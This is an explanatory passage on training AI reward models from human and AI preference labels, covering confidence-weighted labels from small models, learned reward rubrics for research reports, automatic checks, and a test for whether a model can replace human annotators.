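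The small share of human labels made a large difference. In a single-round test, filtering new pairs with AI labels alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, while filtering them with human labels raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI annotators similar human-checked pairs added 0.9 points to the gain from AI labels alone. Different starting points may explain why cheap synthetic data succeeded for Banerjee and colleagues. They began with models that had no preference training, while the Skywork researchers began with a reward model that was already good. Models may learn the obvious preferences quickly from AI labels and gain little from them after that.

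A second test compared three ways of preparing annotators:

| What annotators had | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines written for that pair | 72.1 |
| Also the full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

This is some of the most direct evidence on whether written guidance improves labels, and it is only mildly encouraging. The same people labeled a different set of pairs under each condition, and differences between the sets could account for up to 0.6 points. The 0.7-point gain from the guidelines is barely larger than that, but the 2.1-point gain from the full protocol is more convincing. The full protocol also let annotators consult a chatbot, which NVIDIA prohibited, as long as they made the final decision themselves. This makes the labels harder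 to classify as human or AI.

The third approach uses a very small model as the annotator. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić trained models with 125 million or 500 million parameters on a fraction of the human-labeled pairs, then used the models to label the rest. They treated the gap between a small model's scores for the two responses as its confidence. Training a larger model on only the most confident 30% of these labels worked better than training it on human labels.

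Their final method keeps every pair but gives it a weight:

weight = 2 × σ(score of chosen response − score of rejected response) − 1

A gap of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.10, a gap of 1 gives 0.46, and a gap of 3 gives 0.91. With human labels for only 20% of HH-RLHF, about 34,000 pairs, this method beat ordinary DPO trained on all the human labels.

A small model can plausibly improve on the labels it was trained on, because random mistakes in them tend to cancel out. But the small model is most confident about pairs with obvious differences, and a reward model scored the results. If the reward model gives higher scores for the same obvious features, the gain will look larger than it is. Each result also comes from a single training run.

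### Reward rubrics learned from human choices

A preference label records which response won but not why, so it is a crude guide for training a model to write long reports. A reward rubric gives more detail. It is a checklist of weighted criteria for one prompt, and an AI judge scores each response against every item. Experts can write good checklists, but writing one for each of thousands of prompts takes too much of their time.

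Lv and colleagues, whose annotation protocol for research reports appeared earlier, used human choices to train a model that writes the checklists. The judge scores each item from 1 to 10, and a report's total is the weighted average. Here is an invented checklist for the question of whether a town should replace its diesel buses with electric ones:

| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
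| Compares costs over the life of a bus | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Covers range in cold weather | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Makes a clear recommendation | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Weighted average | | 6.9 | 5.9 |

If annotators preferred Report A, the checklist earns a reward of +1. With weights of 2, 5 and 3 instead, Report B would outscore Report A by 7.1 to 6.2, and the reward would be −1. The model also loses a point if software can't read its checklist, and a second AI judge rewards checklists that are coherent, relevant and thorough. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write the kinds of checklists that earn high rewards.

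The researchers held back a tenth of their 5,651 pairs for testing. The table shows how often each method picked the report that most annotators preferred.

| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| One general rubric written by people | 48.8% |
| GPT-5 chooses directly | 59.9% |
| GPT-5 writes a checklist for each question | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-30B writes the checklist, without extra training | 58.5% |
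| Qwen3-30B, trained to imitate GPT-5's checklists | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, trained on human choices alone | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, trained on human choices and the other two rewards | 65.7% |

Human choices account for most of the improvement. With about 565 test pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the one-point difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

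Two annotators agreed on 71.4% of these pairs, and Lv and colleagues treat that as a practical ceiling on any model's accuracy. The real ceiling is probably higher, because the model has to predict the majority of three votes, which is less noisy than one person's choice. If all the pairs were equally difficult, a perfect predictor would match the majority 92% of the time. The ceiling would be as low as 71.4% only if annotators were unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on all the others.

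The learned checklists made a bigger difference when the researchers used them to train a research assistant. On DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research questions, the assistant scored 41.8 before this training, 42.9 after training with a general rubric, 43.4 with GPT-5's checklists, and 49.3 with the learned checklists. Google's Gemini Deep Research scored 49.7. AI judges assign these scores, so the study doesn't show that people would like the new reports that much more. Still, the researchers used about 17,000 human votes to build a tool that developers can apply to any number of new questions.

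### Where automatic checks have replaced preferences

Some tasks need no human or AI opinion about quality. Besides math problems with known answers, *Skywork-Reward-V2* lists code that a program can test, and Lv and colleagues add short research questions with a single verifiable answer.

| Task | Usual source of the reward |
|---|---|
| Math problems with a known answer | Comparison with the answer |
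| Code with a test suite | Running the tests |
| Short factual research questions | Comparison with the answer |
| Long research reports | Reward rubrics, sometimes learned from human choices |
| Conversation, advice and fiction | Human or AI preferences |

Automatic checks miss whatever they don't test, so a program can pass every test and still be hard to read. Human choices also remain useful for checking AI judges, even when developers no longer train on them directly.

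### When a model may replace annotators

There is no natural passing score for a model's agreement with people, so even a high rate doesn't show that the model is good enough. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose comparing the model with the people it would replace. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 examples. The test is whether the model's labels are at least as good as those of a randomly chosen annotator, after allowing for the model being cheaper and faster.

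A simple way to see the idea is to leave out one person at a time and check who agrees more with the others, that person or the model. The *TaP* figures allow a rough version for GPT-4:

| Person left out | Their average agreement with the other two | GPT-4's average agreement with the same two |
|---|---|---|
| First student | 77.7% | 86.1% |
| Second student | 79.3% | 81.3% |
| Third student | 78.3% | 83.8% |

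GPT-4 does better each time, so it looks like a reasonable substitute for these students on these prompts. The result was the opposite for research reports, where GPT-5 matched the annotators' majority on 60% of pairs, while two annotators agreed on 71%. A builder therefore needs to repeat the test for each new kind of task.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four ways of prompting them on ten datasets, which included other labels besides preferences. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed the test with at least one prompt. Because they tried 24 combinations of model and prompt, some of these passes may be due to luck. Choosing the model and prompt on one set of examples and running the test on another would reduce this risk. Adding worked examples to the prompt generally helped the models, but asking them to reason step by step did not.

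Fifty examples is also a small sample. At 75% agreement, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, so a test this size can miss a moderate difference between a model and a person.

Whether a model that passes the test should replace human annotators also depends on why the developer asked them. If they stand in for the developer or supply facts, an equally accurate model can do the same job. But if they were asked because the public has a right to decide, a role Coyne calls authority, using a model to predict their votes does not give them a say.
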